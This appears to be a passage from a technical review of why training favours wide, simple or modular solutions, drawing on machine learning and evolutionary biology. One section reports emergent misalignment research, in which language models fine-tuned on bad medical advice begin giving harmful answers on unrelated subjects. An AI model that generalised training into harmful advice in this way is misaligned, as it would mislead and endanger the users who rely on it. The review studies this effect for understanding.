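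Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that match to a poor choice of starting weights. They produced 2,000 small networks with each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang et al. used, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and random sampling 82.8%. Those weights were so large that a network's predictions became very confident as soon as it fitted the images, so the loss had almost no slope left for SGD to follow. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while random sampling stayed about the same.

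The optimiser clearly mattered in this experiment. Making the networks wider, with more units per layer, also improved SGD but not random sampling, whereas adding layers tended to hurt both. However, Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training images in two classes, because random sampling soon becomes impractical as images are added. Labelling each image by a coin toss has a one in 65,536 chance of fitting 16 images and about a one in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32.

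*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) scaled up to 600 images in ten classes using a method from statistical physics. A random walk repeatedly changes a few weights and records the accuracy on training and test images. It then becomes less likely to return to combinations of accuracies it has already visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally, the size of these reductions in probability shows how much of the volume of weight space each combination occupies. The method could then identify the most likely test accuracy of a network drawn at random from those that fit the training images perfectly.

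| MNIST training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap shrank with more data, and Pakman and colleagues argue that this reconciles the earlier results. With few examples, the solutions that fit them vary widely in how well they generalise, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. More examples rule out many of the bad ones, so a typical remaining solution is also fairly good.

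The trend is less clear in errors than in accuracies. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. On a similar data set of clothing pictures, the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. The networks had around 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, so these results are weak evidence about modern language models.

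Theoretical results are not uniform either. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, in matrix factorisation, random sampling generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Peleg and Hein had found that width had almost no effect on how well random sampling generalises and that depth harmed it, while Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks did better. The architecture evidently accounts for some of the generalisation, but how much depends on the task and the amount of data.

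Large volume might also have benefits that accuracy on new examples does not measure. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam, with networks sampled to favour large volumes, where both kinds solved the same arithmetic task. After both kinds memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%. This result concerns robustness to further training and does not show that a larger volume made the original solution more general.

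### General need not mean intended

A general solution can apply a lesson far more widely than the trainers wanted. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned language models on bad advice in a narrow field, such as medicine. The models also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to that field. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

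A model could instead have learned to give bad advice only about medicine. The team showed that this narrow solution exists by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, because it fitted the bad advice better for the same size of change to the model. It was also more stable, since random changes to the learned parameters damaged its performance on the training task less.

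A plausible explanation is that the original model already represents something like a harmful or careless adviser. One change then moves the model towards that behaviour in every domain, while confining the behaviour to medicine requires an extra condition. In PAC-Bayes terms, the general solution may be close to a prior centred on the original model. How simple a solution is would then depend on what the model had already learned.

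The trainers cannot use the bound to tell which of the two solutions they have. The bound applies to new questions from the same source as the training data, and both solutions answer medical questions with the bad advice they learned to give. They differ on subjects that the training data never covered. Stability and efficiency can therefore favour a solution that is more general in the ordinary sense but worse for its users.

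These comparisons fit the idea that training favours wide and economical solutions, but they do not show which property matters more. Gradient descent might reach the general solution because that solution requires a smaller change, and its stability might be a side effect. The models had also already been trained extensively, so the results do not show what a network would learn from bad medical advice alone.

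### How past environments can prepare a lineage

Evolution has no foresight, but it can produce organisms that cope with a new environment if that environment shares some structure with past ones. The past environments are like training data, and the new one is like a test.

Suppose an animal has four traits, each of which can be large (+) or small (−). Past environments have favoured ++++, ++−− and −−++, so the first two traits always matched and so did the last two. A new environment favours −−−−. If each trait has its own gene, a lineage at −−++ needs two mutations. If development links the traits in each pair, a single mutation changes both. With a mutation chance of one in a million per gene, an offspring has a one in a million chance of having the new form if the traits are linked, compared with one in a trillion if they are not.

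In 2017 Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues simulated this process with networks of interacting genes that controlled how an organism developed. Selection favoured different forms in a series of environments, and the networks gradually came to reflect the regularities these forms shared. Some lineages could then produce suitable forms that no earlier environment had favoured. Others became too closely adapted to past forms, much as a neural network can overfit its training examples. Noise in the environments and pressure for fewer connections helped prevent this.

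The benefit depends on the regularity continuing. If the next environment favours +−+−, an animal with linked traits is worse off than one whose traits can change separately. The simulation therefore shows how a lineage can be prepared for new combinations of familiar demands, but not for every new environment.

In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2026) proposes that the number of regulatory connections matters more than their arrangement. He draws on double descent, a pattern in machine learning. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data often falls at first, then rises to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. With more parameters still, the error falls again. One explanation he gives is essentially the volume hypothesis.

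In Frank's analogy, regulatory connections are the parameters and a lineage's history of selection is the training data. He predicts that yeast should generalise more than bacteria, and multicellular organisms more than single cells. He also predicts that older circuits should generalise better than recently evolved ones, because error can also fall a second time over the course of learning. The article presents no new data, and these comparisons would be hard to interpret because yeast and bacteria differ in many ways besides the number of regulatory connections.

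The analogy also depends on evolution finding the simple solutions. In a small population with few mutations, the random walk described earlier spends equal time at every genotype in a neutral network, so it resembles random sampling more than gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues found in their experiments that random sampling did much worse than gradient descent when there were few training examples. Nobody knows how many independent examples a lineage's history amounts to, or whether real genomes have enough regulatory connections to be past the peak in the error curve. A simulation could test the main prediction by evolving gene networks of different sizes in the same environments and then exposing them to new ones.

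## Whether width alone favours modular structure

If modular solutions tolerate small changes better than non-modular ones, selection for width would favour modularity even when the task never changes and connections carry no penalty. Wentworth gave three informal arguments for this in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021). The third contains a sign error, and a later argument about degeneracy is the best replacement.

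### Hidden parameters and contained damage

The first argument is that modular solutions are wide because the interfaces between modules are narrow. A module may contain many parameters but pass only a few numbers to the rest of the system, so many changes to its parameters should leave those numbers, and therefore the system's performance, the same. For example, an engineer could rewire a calculator's adding circuit in many ways without affecting the display.

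However, a network with no modules also has many internal parameters and few outputs. Suppose a network has 200 parameters and one output, and its answers to ten examples must stay the same. These ten conditions normally leave 190 flat directions. Now suppose the network consists of two modules in sequence, and the first passes one number to the second. Keeping that number the same on all ten examples adds ten conditions and leaves 180 flat directions, all of which were already among the 190. The argument therefore shows that a modular network has flat directions, but not that a non-modular one has fewer.

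A narrow interface could still help by discarding information, which Hebbar linked to wide minima. But a network can discard information without having modules. For example, a network that always outputs zero ignores its input and can sit in a very wide minimum without requiring separate parts.

Wentworth's second argument, which he called more questionable, is that modularity limits the damage from mutations. Most mutations in a modular system affect only one module, whereas a mutation in a tangled system might disturb everything. If the modular system can cope with losing a module, its performance falls only slightly.

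The proviso often fails, since an animal whose heart stops will die however healthy its other organs are. The argument also depends on how much damage a mutation does in the tangled system. With squared error, one output that is wrong by 1 adds 1 to the loss. If a mutation makes ten outputs wrong by 1, it adds 10, and confining it to one module would reduce the loss. But if it makes each of the ten wrong by 0.1, it adds 0.1, and concentrating all the damage in one output would raise that to 1.

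In a comment on Wentworth's post, Charlie Steiner suggested that the modularity of animal bodies might have the opposite explanation. Modules may be useful because they let small genetic changes have large effects that are not automatically harmful. For example, a small mutation can add an entire body segment, and the simple interfaces between segments make such a large change survivable. Wentworth's example of flies that grow legs in place of antennae fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Wentworth's.

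### The sign error

The third argument uses the Hessian, whose diagonal entries are the curvatures for each parameter alone and whose other entries measure how strongly parameters interact. Wentworth measured width by the determinant, which for two parameters is the product of the diagonal entries minus the square of the interaction term. Weaker interactions make the determinant larger, which means a narrower peak, but Wentworth concluded that they make the peak broader.

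Consider the loss

w₁² + c·w₁w₂ + w₂²

where c is the strength of the interaction, between −2 and 2. The Hessian is [[2, c], [c, 2]], its determinant is 4 − c², and its eigenvalues are 2 + c and 2 − c. The settings with a loss of at most ε form an ellipse with area

2πε / √(4 − c²)

A stronger interaction therefore makes the low-loss region larger. The ellipse becomes narrower in one direction, but it lengthens by more in the other.

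| Interaction c | Largest curvature | Trace | Low-loss area compared with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 1.9 | 3.9 | 4 | 3.20 |

The same is true with more parameters. If the loss curves upward in every direction, removing the interactions between two groups of parameters without changing the rest of the Hessian cannot increase the low-loss volume in this approximation.

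The table also shows that the answer depends on how width is measured. Interaction makes the solution wider if width is measured by volume. It does not change the trace, so neither small random mutations nor label noise with short steps would favour either kind of solution. But it raises the largest curvature, so the solution is sharper by that measure. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.8 can settle only where the largest curvature is below 2.5, so it can settle at the minimum with c = 0 but not at the one with c = 1. The stability limit can therefore favour weak interactions in this example, although Wentworth's argument was about volume.

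Lucius Bushnaq, who led the 2024 work on degeneracy, pointed out in a comment that, with a single parameter, Wentworth's measure would count a more sharply curved peak as broader. Wentworth replied that it was "embarrassingly plausible that I made a sign error". He had pictured broad basins as roughly circular, and long, narrow ones as having both a small volume and a small determinant. He suspected his mistake was holding the diagonal entries fixed.

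One participant in the discussion proposed using the inverse of the Hessian, whose determinant grows with the low-loss volume. The result reverses if the inverse's diagonal is held fixed instead of the Hessian's. The Hessian's diagonal determines how far one parameter can move while the other stays still, whereas the inverse's diagonal determines how far it can move if the other adjusts to compensate. When these larger ranges are fixed, the ellipse has to fit inside a box of constant size, and it fills less of the box as it tilts. The degree of interaction at c = 1 then makes the area 13% smaller instead of 15% larger.

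The repair works only because of an arbitrary choice of what to hold fixed. Two real solutions to the same task usually differ in their diagonal entries as well as their interactions, and neither evolution nor gradient descent keeps either diagonal constant.

The interaction term c is also a poor measure of modularity. In the model w₁u + w₂v from the section on description length, if both features are always +1 or −1, c is twice the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.5 gives c = 1, and the valley is wider because the features partly duplicate each other. That duplication depends on the data and does not require any connection between the features inside the network.

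A change of coordinates can remove the interaction. If we use the sum and difference of the two weights as coordinates, the off-diagonal entries become zero, but the valley keeps its shape. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) raises a similar issue for a network's activity, which may look mixed when studied neuron by neuron but separate into independent parts in other coordinates.

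### Free directions in separate modules

Another weakness of the determinant is that a single flat direction makes it zero. The local learning coefficient, λ, can still compare solutions with flat directions.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore based their argument on λ. They define the effective parameter count as 2λ, using a loss that measures how far the network's outputs move from their original values. The number of degrees of freedom is the actual parameter count minus the effective count. If a network has three parameters and the loss is w₁², the effective count is 1, and there are two degrees of freedom because the other two parameters can vary in any combination without changing the loss.

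Free directions can also interfere with each other. At the centre of the earlier cross-shaped valley, w₁²w₂², moving one parameter stops the other from being free. The effective count is 1, so the two apparent free directions provide only one degree of freedom. Interference can also remove a fraction of a degree of freedom. With the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the effective count is 0.5, which leaves 1.5 degrees of freedom.

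Suppose one module has a free parameter s and another has a free parameter t. If the modules are completely separate, any combination of s and t leaves the loss unchanged. If a connection between them makes the output change by s × t, the loss becomes s²t². This is the same cross-shaped valley, where each parameter is free only while the other stays at zero.

For the general case, Bushnaq and colleagues divide the parameters into those inside the first module, those inside the second, and those that connect the two. If the connecting parameters stay at zero, the loss is the sum of a part that depends only on the first module and a part that depends only on the second, so the modules' degrees of freedom add up. If one module has 60 and the other has 40, the whole network has 100. Connecting the modules could make some of their free directions interfere, which would leave fewer than 100.

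This improves on Wentworth's first argument by comparing separate modules with connected ones, instead of relying only on modules having hidden parameters. It also avoids his sign error, because it doesn't assume that a smaller Hessian entry means a wider valley.

### Modules joined by a few variables

Useful modules usually exchange some information. For example, one module might recognise a handwritten digit and pass it to another that does arithmetic. The first module can change how it analyses the pen strokes as long as it still passes on the right digit. If the second module also used the thickness of the strokes, the first would have to keep passing that on too.

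Bushnaq and colleagues represent this by adding a penalty to the first module's loss:

constrained loss = original loss + average squared change in each variable passed on

The average is over the training examples. A direction that is free under this constrained loss leaves everything the second module receives unchanged, so it cannot interfere with the second module's free directions. If the connecting parameters are held fixed, the two modules' degrees of freedom can again be added, but the first module now has fewer. Each additional variable passed between the modules normally removes more, so a narrow interface helps by imposing few constraints.

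The strength of a connection matters as well. If a variable reaches the second module through a weight w, changing the variable raises the loss in proportion to w². When w is no larger than √ε, where ε is the permitted loss, the connection has practically no effect. For values between √ε and 1, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate the lost degrees of freedom as

loss of freedom = (1 − 2 ln w / ln ε) × loss at full strength

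| Connection strength w | Share of full cost, ε = 0.0001 | Share of full cost, ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

At the looser tolerance, two connections of strength 0.1 count as much as one of strength 1. If the strengths were simply added up, the single connection would count five times as much as the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest looking for modules by dividing a network into parts so that the sum of log(strength/√ε) over the connections between parts is as small as possible.

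The formula assumes that the variables impose independent constraints, each with a similar cost at full strength. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this to hold rarely and offer the result as a rough first guess. The best division into modules can also change with ε, because a connection that is negligible at one tolerance may matter at a stricter one.

### What the argument leaves out

The calculation covers only the parameters inside the modules, with the connections between them fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that changing the connections could create further free directions, and that these might interfere with the others. They therefore do not conclude that more modular networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts.

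Correcting this omission can remove the whole advantage. In the example with s and t, let k be the strength of the connection, so that the loss is (kst)². The effective count is 0 if k is fixed at 0, and 1 if k is fixed at 1. But if k can vary like any other parameter, the effective count is 1 at both solutions. The separate modules can then vary freely only if k stays close to zero, and this constraint on k cancels the degree of freedom they had gained.

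Width alone does not favour weights near zero. If a weight can start anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability, keeping it within 0.1 of either zero or 0.7 takes 3.3 bits. To split two layers of 20 units into two separate halves, 200 of the 400 weights between the layers have to be near zero, which takes about 660 bits at that precision. A tangled solution has an advantage in width only if it lets those weights vary more. A penalty on connections, which is a separate cause, would favour zero directly.

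Modular solutions may also be rare. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that real networks might have far more non-modular solutions than modular ones, or no modular solutions with low loss. If a typical modular solution filled a million times as much volume as a non-modular one, but non-modular solutions were a billion times as common, a random draw would still be about a thousand times as likely to land on a non-modular solution as a modular one.

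They also write that they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have lower effective parameter counts. Reuse might be such a reason. Suppose two tasks need the same preprocessing, which takes 30 effective parameters, and each needs another 10 of its own. Two separate modules would use 80, while a network that shares the preprocessing would use 50 plus whatever the extra interface needs. The shared part could count as a module, so reuse is compatible with some kinds of modularity, but it works against keeping the two tasks separate.

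### The limited evidence from experiments

A direct test would compare the volume around modular and non-modular solutions that have the same architecture, the same loss and similar outputs. A second test would increase the pressure towards width, without adding a connection penalty or changing the task, and check whether networks became more modular. Nobody seems to have published either test in full. In 2022 a team that included Bushnaq wrote that modular solutions seemed wider in simple networks on a small image-recognition task, but they gave no measurements.

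Bushnaq and colleagues tested a related method for finding modules, which rewrites each layer in coordinates that remove some of the degeneracy. On toy models, the result was sparse, modular and easy to interpret, but the method was much less useful on large language models. This is some evidence that degeneracy can hide a network's structure. However, the method could fail on a modular network, and its success on a toy model does not show that width made the model modular.

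*Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (2024) comes closer to testing the link between modularity and width by comparing modular and non-modular recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. The modular networks were more robust to changes in their connections but less robust to changes in the time constants that control how quickly neurons respond. Modular networks with only five neurons per module seemed more sensitive to both kinds of change than larger modular networks. A modular solution can be wider in some directions and narrower in others, so the effect depends on which parameters are disturbed during selection. The modules were built into the networks, so the results do not show whether a preference for wide solutions would have produced them.

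Noise might also produce modules without favouring width in general. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports modular connections in networks trained with a penalty based on Poisson noise, which grows with the strength of the signal. In the arguments from width, by contrast, all small changes to the parameters count equally.

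## How changing goals and connection costs make evolved networks modular

Organisms have organs and other separable parts, but the circuits that simple genetic algorithms evolve are usually not modular. Mutation should already put fragile designs at some disadvantage in these algorithms, but this has rarely produced modules when the task is fixed. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) give two reasons in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*: non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones, and they usually perform slightly better. Even a simulation that starts from a modular design soon loses it, because at least one of the many possible connections between modules nearly always improves the score.

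Biologists have therefore looked for conditions found in real evolution but missing from these simulations. The two they have studied most are changing tasks and connection costs.

### Goals that share subproblems

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute in Israel tried changing the task during evolution. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. One goal was to compute

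(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. With this goal fixed, evolution typically produced compact, non-modular circuits, including one with 10 gates. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between this formula and

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

These are modularly varying goals whose shared subproblems are the two XORs. Circuits that evolved under them typically had one module for each XOR and a third that combined the results. These circuits were less compact, with 11 gates in one example.

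A circuit with separate XOR modules needs few mutations when the goal changes. Let p and q be the outputs of the two modules. Three NAND gates can compute p OR q: the first receives p at both inputs and outputs "not p", the second does the same with q, and the third combines their outputs. If one input wire on each of the first two gates moves, so that both gates receive p and q, the circuit computes p AND q instead, and the XOR modules stay the same. In a tangled circuit, the gates that compute the XORs may also help to combine them, so a change of goal could require many mutations at once.

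Kashtan and Alon found the same pattern in neural networks whose input was an eight-pixel "retina". The goal switched between deciding whether both halves of the retina contained an object and deciding whether either half did. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) later ran this task in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. At the best switching rates, the modularity score Q reached roughly 0.4, compared with 0.18 under a fixed goal.

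Changing the goal also made evolution faster. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, counted the generations a random initial population needed to reach a given goal. Modularly varying goals shortened this time, and they helped most with the hardest goals. For logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as the time needed under a fixed goal to the power 0.7, so a goal that took 100 times as long to reach had a speedup about 25 times as large. Switching between random goals rarely helped as much. One explanation is that changing the goal lets a population stuck on a local peak move again, and a related goal moves it in a useful direction.

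### What changing goals select for

The 2009 model is simple enough to show why modules appear. It has two inputs and two outputs, and each output should copy its own input. If the first output gives weight a to the first input and b to the second, the modular solution is (1, 0), because the second input then has no effect. The first goal tests only the input (1, 1), for which the output should be 1. The fitness is

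−(a + b − 1)² − ε(a² + b²)

where the second term is a small cost for maintaining the weights. This is almost the toy model with two weights from the first section. Every point on the line a + b = 1 gives the right output, and the cost makes (½, ½) the best of them, so a fixed goal leads to a non-modular solution.

Under the second goal, the first output should again be 1, but for the input (1, −1). The solutions lie on the line a − b = 1, which crosses the first line at (1, 0). When the goals alternate, the population moves towards one line and then the other until it reaches the modular solution, where they cross.

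With ε = 0.01, the fixed-goal landscape has a curvature of 4.02 across the line but only 0.02 along it, so evolution reaches the line quickly and then moves slowly along it. If the goals alternate rapidly, the average landscape has a curvature of 2.02 in every direction, and the slowest part of the approach is about 100 times faster.

Evolution favors the modular solution, (1, 0), because it keeps working when the goal changes, not because it is wider than the alternatives. As in the toy model, all solutions to a fixed goal are equally wide. Alternating between goals replaces the long ridge with a steep peak, and the region of nearly optimal settings around that peak is about seven times smaller.

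Change over time is not essential in this model, because alternating rapidly between two goals has the same effect as selecting for the average score on both. The outcome depends on which solutions the goals share. Kashtan and colleagues note that if two non-modular goals share a non-modular solution, evolution quickly converges on it rather than a modular one. In larger versions of the model, most pairs of random goals share no solution, and evolution then fails to find a good solution to either goal.

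The logic circuits work differently, since no single circuit can compute both the AND formula and the OR formula. The population has to mutate after every switch, and the lineages whose circuits are only a few mutations from solving the next goal do best. The 2009 model represents this with goals whose modular solutions differ slightly. The population first becomes modular and then moves back and forth between the two solutions. Each goal has to last long enough for the population to reach its solution, but not so long that the population drifts far along the ridge. If the goal stops changing, the drift continues and the modules gradually disappear.

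Populations that adapt in this way may need some fragile genes. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, found that genomes evolved under modularly varying goals contain "trigger" positions, where a minimal mutation greatly changes one module and has little effect on the others. Under the current goal, a mutation at such a position could be very harmful. This finding fits Charlie Steiner's suggestion that modules let small genetic changes have large, useful effects, and is almost the opposite of the argument that modules are wide.

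### Doubts about changing goals

The effect depends on the details of the simulation. Clune and colleagues found that it weakened when the goal changed too slowly. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) cites several studies in which it did not appear in other types of network.

*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that modularity also failed to increase in a simulation of hosts and parasites with alternating targets, at any combination of parameters. This may have been because the entire target changed each time, so successive targets had no part in common, but modules also failed to evolve when only half of the genes took part in the contest.

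In 2022, a team including Bushnaq tried to reproduce the 2005 experiment and tentatively concluded that it did not replicate, although the paper's outdated conventions made exact replication hard. The team suspected that switching rapidly between a few fixed goals might adapt a network to that particular switch, so it proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with shared subproblems. Since Clune and colleagues did obtain the effect, it is probably real but narrower than the first results suggested.

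It is also unclear how often natural environments change in a modular way, or fast enough to matter. Bacteria whose surroundings change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which fits the theory. But other researchers have suggested that the way these networks grow could make them modular without any selection for modules.

### Charging for connections

Clune and colleagues tested whether a cost for connections could produce modules when the task never changes. They evolved networks for 25,000 generations to decide whether both halves of the retina contained an object. Selection in one group favoured only accuracy. In the other, it also favoured a lower connection cost, by default the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This cost counted only 25% of the time, so accuracy still mattered more.

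| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The higher Q is weak evidence by itself, because Clune and colleagues found that even randomly generated networks were more modular when their connection costs were low. A connection cost also raised Q on a task that required information from all eight pixels, though by less than on the retina task. The split between left and right is more convincing, because it matches the structure of the problem. In 39% of the runs with a connection cost, the network also contained one node that perfectly answered the left half of the problem and another that answered the right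 half, which never happened in the runs without the cost.

Several controls suggest that the connection cost itself made the networks modular. Replacing the cost with a random number did not have the same effect, so selecting for two things at once is not enough to explain the result. Counting connections worked as well as measuring their length. When the researchers scrambled the input positions so that pixels from the same half were no longer close together, Q still reached 0.35.

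A connection cost is a direct penalty on connections. Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity, and found perfect networks across the whole range. Selection for accuracy alone therefore does little to favour modularity. But among the perfect networks with the lowest costs, lower cost went with higher modularity, so selection for lower cost pushes the population towards modules, even without a wide optimum or a changing environment.

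The effect of a connection cost depends on how it is calculated. The 2009 model also penalizes its weights, but this penalty pushes it away from the modular solution. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights, so it is half as large for two weights of ½ as for a single weight of 1. A penalty on the number of connections has the opposite effect, because (½, ½) uses two connections and (1, 0) uses one.

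Changing goals and connection costs together produced more modularity than a connection cost alone. A connection cost alone produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their best, and it did not depend on finding the right switching rate. The connection-cost explanation is strongest for brains and blood vessels, where there is good evidence that selection has reduced the total length of connections. The costs are more speculative for gene networks. Clune and colleagues suggest that a gene has room for only so many regulatory proteins to bind nearby, and that longer signalling chains could delay urgent responses. Nobody has shown that such costs are large enough to make a bacterium's gene network modular.

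### Hierarchy, adaptation and forgetting

Connection costs can also produce hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) gave networks a logic problem with three levels. The networks had to combine eight inputs in pairs with AND, combine the four results in pairs with XOR, and combine the last two with AND. Networks that evolved without a connection cost tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer, while those that evolved with one usually solved the subproblems first and then combined the results.

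Hierarchy and modularity rose together, so Mengistu and colleagues added a third group of networks, selected for accuracy, low connection costs and low modularity. These networks were no more modular than those evolved without a connection cost, but they were more hierarchical and adapted faster to a new problem. The researchers conclude that hierarchy helps adaptation independently of modularity.

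That conclusion is uncertain because the third group also had a connection cost, and networks evolved under such a cost have fewer connections to adjust. Mengistu and colleagues mention sparseness as a possible reason for fast adaptation. Likewise, the retina networks might have been able to adapt in three generations as much because they were small as because they were modular.

Ellefsen and colleagues asked whether modules help an animal keep old skills while it learns new ones. Their simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous in summer and which in winter. A lifetime contained three summers and three winters, and every summer had the same foods. The researchers assigned the poisons at random for each lifetime, so a lineage could not inherit the right answers and had to evolve the ability to learn them.

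A connection cost again made the networks more modular. They also learned the foods faster and remembered more when a season returned, although the advantage shrank when seasons were longer. Plausibly, learning in winter changes only the winter module and leaves the summer skills intact. But the cost also reduced the number of connections, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from modularity.

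### Mutations that multiply

Evolution can produce modules on a fixed task without penalizing connections if mutations multiply each connection's strength by a random number. Most simulations add a random number instead. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared the two methods in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*.

They began with two weights, x and y, and the fitness −(x + y − 1)². With both additive and multiplicative mutations, the population soon reached the line x + y = 1. It then spread out along the line with additive mutations, but gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1) with multiplicative ones. If a typical multiplicative mutation changes a weight by 10%, it moves a weight of 1 by 0.1 but a weight of 0.01 by only 0.001. A weight that happens to become small therefore tends to stay small.

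Multiplication can also shrink weights on average. If a weight is equally likely to be multiplied by 0.5 or by 1.5, doing both leaves it at 75% of its original size. This shrinkage is not essential, though, since Friedlander and colleagues obtained the same result with a rule that was equally likely to increase or decrease a weight.

It would be easy to mistake this for selection for width, since mutations to small weights do little harm. But if both weights mutate independently by about 10%, the average loss of fitness is

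0.01 × (x² + y²)

which is 0.005 at (½, ½) and 0.01 at (1, 0). The sparse solution is the more fragile of the two. Populations gather there because mutation moves them away from it slowly, even though selection for tolerance to mutation would favour (½, ½).

A sparse network is not necessarily modular, because its few connections could be spread evenly. Friedlander and colleagues therefore studied a network with two layers of connections, represented by two matrices whose product had to equal a goal matrix. With four inputs and four outputs, the two matrices have 32 entries. If every output depends on every input, multiplicative mutations drive 12 entries close to zero, the most that can be zero while the product still equals the goal. If each output depends on only one input, 24 entries can be zero, and both layers then consist of four separate channels.

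Networks evolved with additive mutations solved the second goal equally well, but their channels stayed mixed. Any mixing in one layer can be undone in the next, so there are infinitely many mixed solutions. The modules therefore require both a task with separable parts and a kind of mutation that favours small weights. Selection also has to be loose enough for the population to escape from non-modular solutions.

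There are good chemical reasons to think that real mutations multiply the binding strength between two molecules rather than add to it. A mutation often adds or removes a small amount of binding energy, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy. Simulated circuits may therefore be so tangled partly because programmers usually simulate mutations by adding random numbers. However, Friedlander and colleagues could not think of a biological experiment that would compare the two rules, because biologists cannot make real mutations additive.

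### Duplication, specialisation and gene exchange

Evolution sometimes copies a whole part at once. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews models in which repeated duplication, followed by small changes to the copies, produces networks that resemble the protein network of yeast, without any selection for modules. But these models do not explain why modules last when better non-modular designs exist. Also, most of the proteins that regulate genes in *E. coli* seem to have come from other organisms rather than from duplication.

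Duplication may still help evolution reach modular designs that it cannot reach in small steps. Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, studied a network with 96 inputs and 48 hidden units. At this size, a hand-built modular design performed slightly better than non-modular ones, but every simulation in which connections evolved gradually got stuck at a non-modular local peak. In simulations that allowed it, copying an existing structure looked like a workable way to reach the better design.

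Another possible cause of modularity is specialisation, where the same genes have to produce different patterns of activity in different circumstances. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* reports that selection for a second pattern raised average modularity from −0.16 to 2.46 on a normalised scale. The increase was larger in sparser networks and also depended on how often the simulation disturbed the network's starting state, which suggests that robustness to changing conditions contributes to modularity.

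Modules may also make gene exchange easier. A bacterium can sometimes take up DNA from another species, and the new gene is more likely to be useful if it doesn't interfere with everything else. Lorenz and colleagues argue that modularity arises spontaneously when organisms exchange genes, their environment changes, and the fitness landscape has many separate peaks. In later simulations by Kashtan and others, populations lived in several environments at once. Modules appeared only if some populations occasionally went extinct, leaving space for newcomers that could adapt quickly. Recombination, which mixes the genes of different individuals, was important for this rapid adaptation.

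Most of these theories assume that modular organisms adapt faster, which is not always true. Lorenz and colleagues describe a calculation for a smooth landscape with a single peak, in which modularity speeds up adaptation if one trait is badly adapted but can slow it down if all traits are equally far from their best values. In *Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning*, ten Tusscher and Hogeweg (2011) argue that biologists had not sufficiently tested the belief that modules make gene networks robust and adaptable. Some modules may have no benefit. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* concludes that the clusters in protein interaction maps could be a by-product of evolution, even though cells divide their functions among separate parts.

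## When gradient-trained networks become modular

Gradient descent on a fixed task usually makes a network somewhat specialised but seldom divides it into cleanly separated parts. Simulated evolution needed changing goals, penalties on connections or multiplicative mutation to produce that separation. Experiments suggest that gradient descent needs similar additions, mainly noise and sparse connections.

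### What ordinary training produces

In one of the first systematic measurements of modularity, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to divide each network's neurons into 12 clusters. They calculated the share of each cluster's connection weight that led to other clusters, then added up the 12 shares to get the network's score. Digit classifiers scored 10.2 to 10.4 before training, so about 86% of a typical cluster's connection weight led to other clusters. Most scored lower after training, so they had become more modular.

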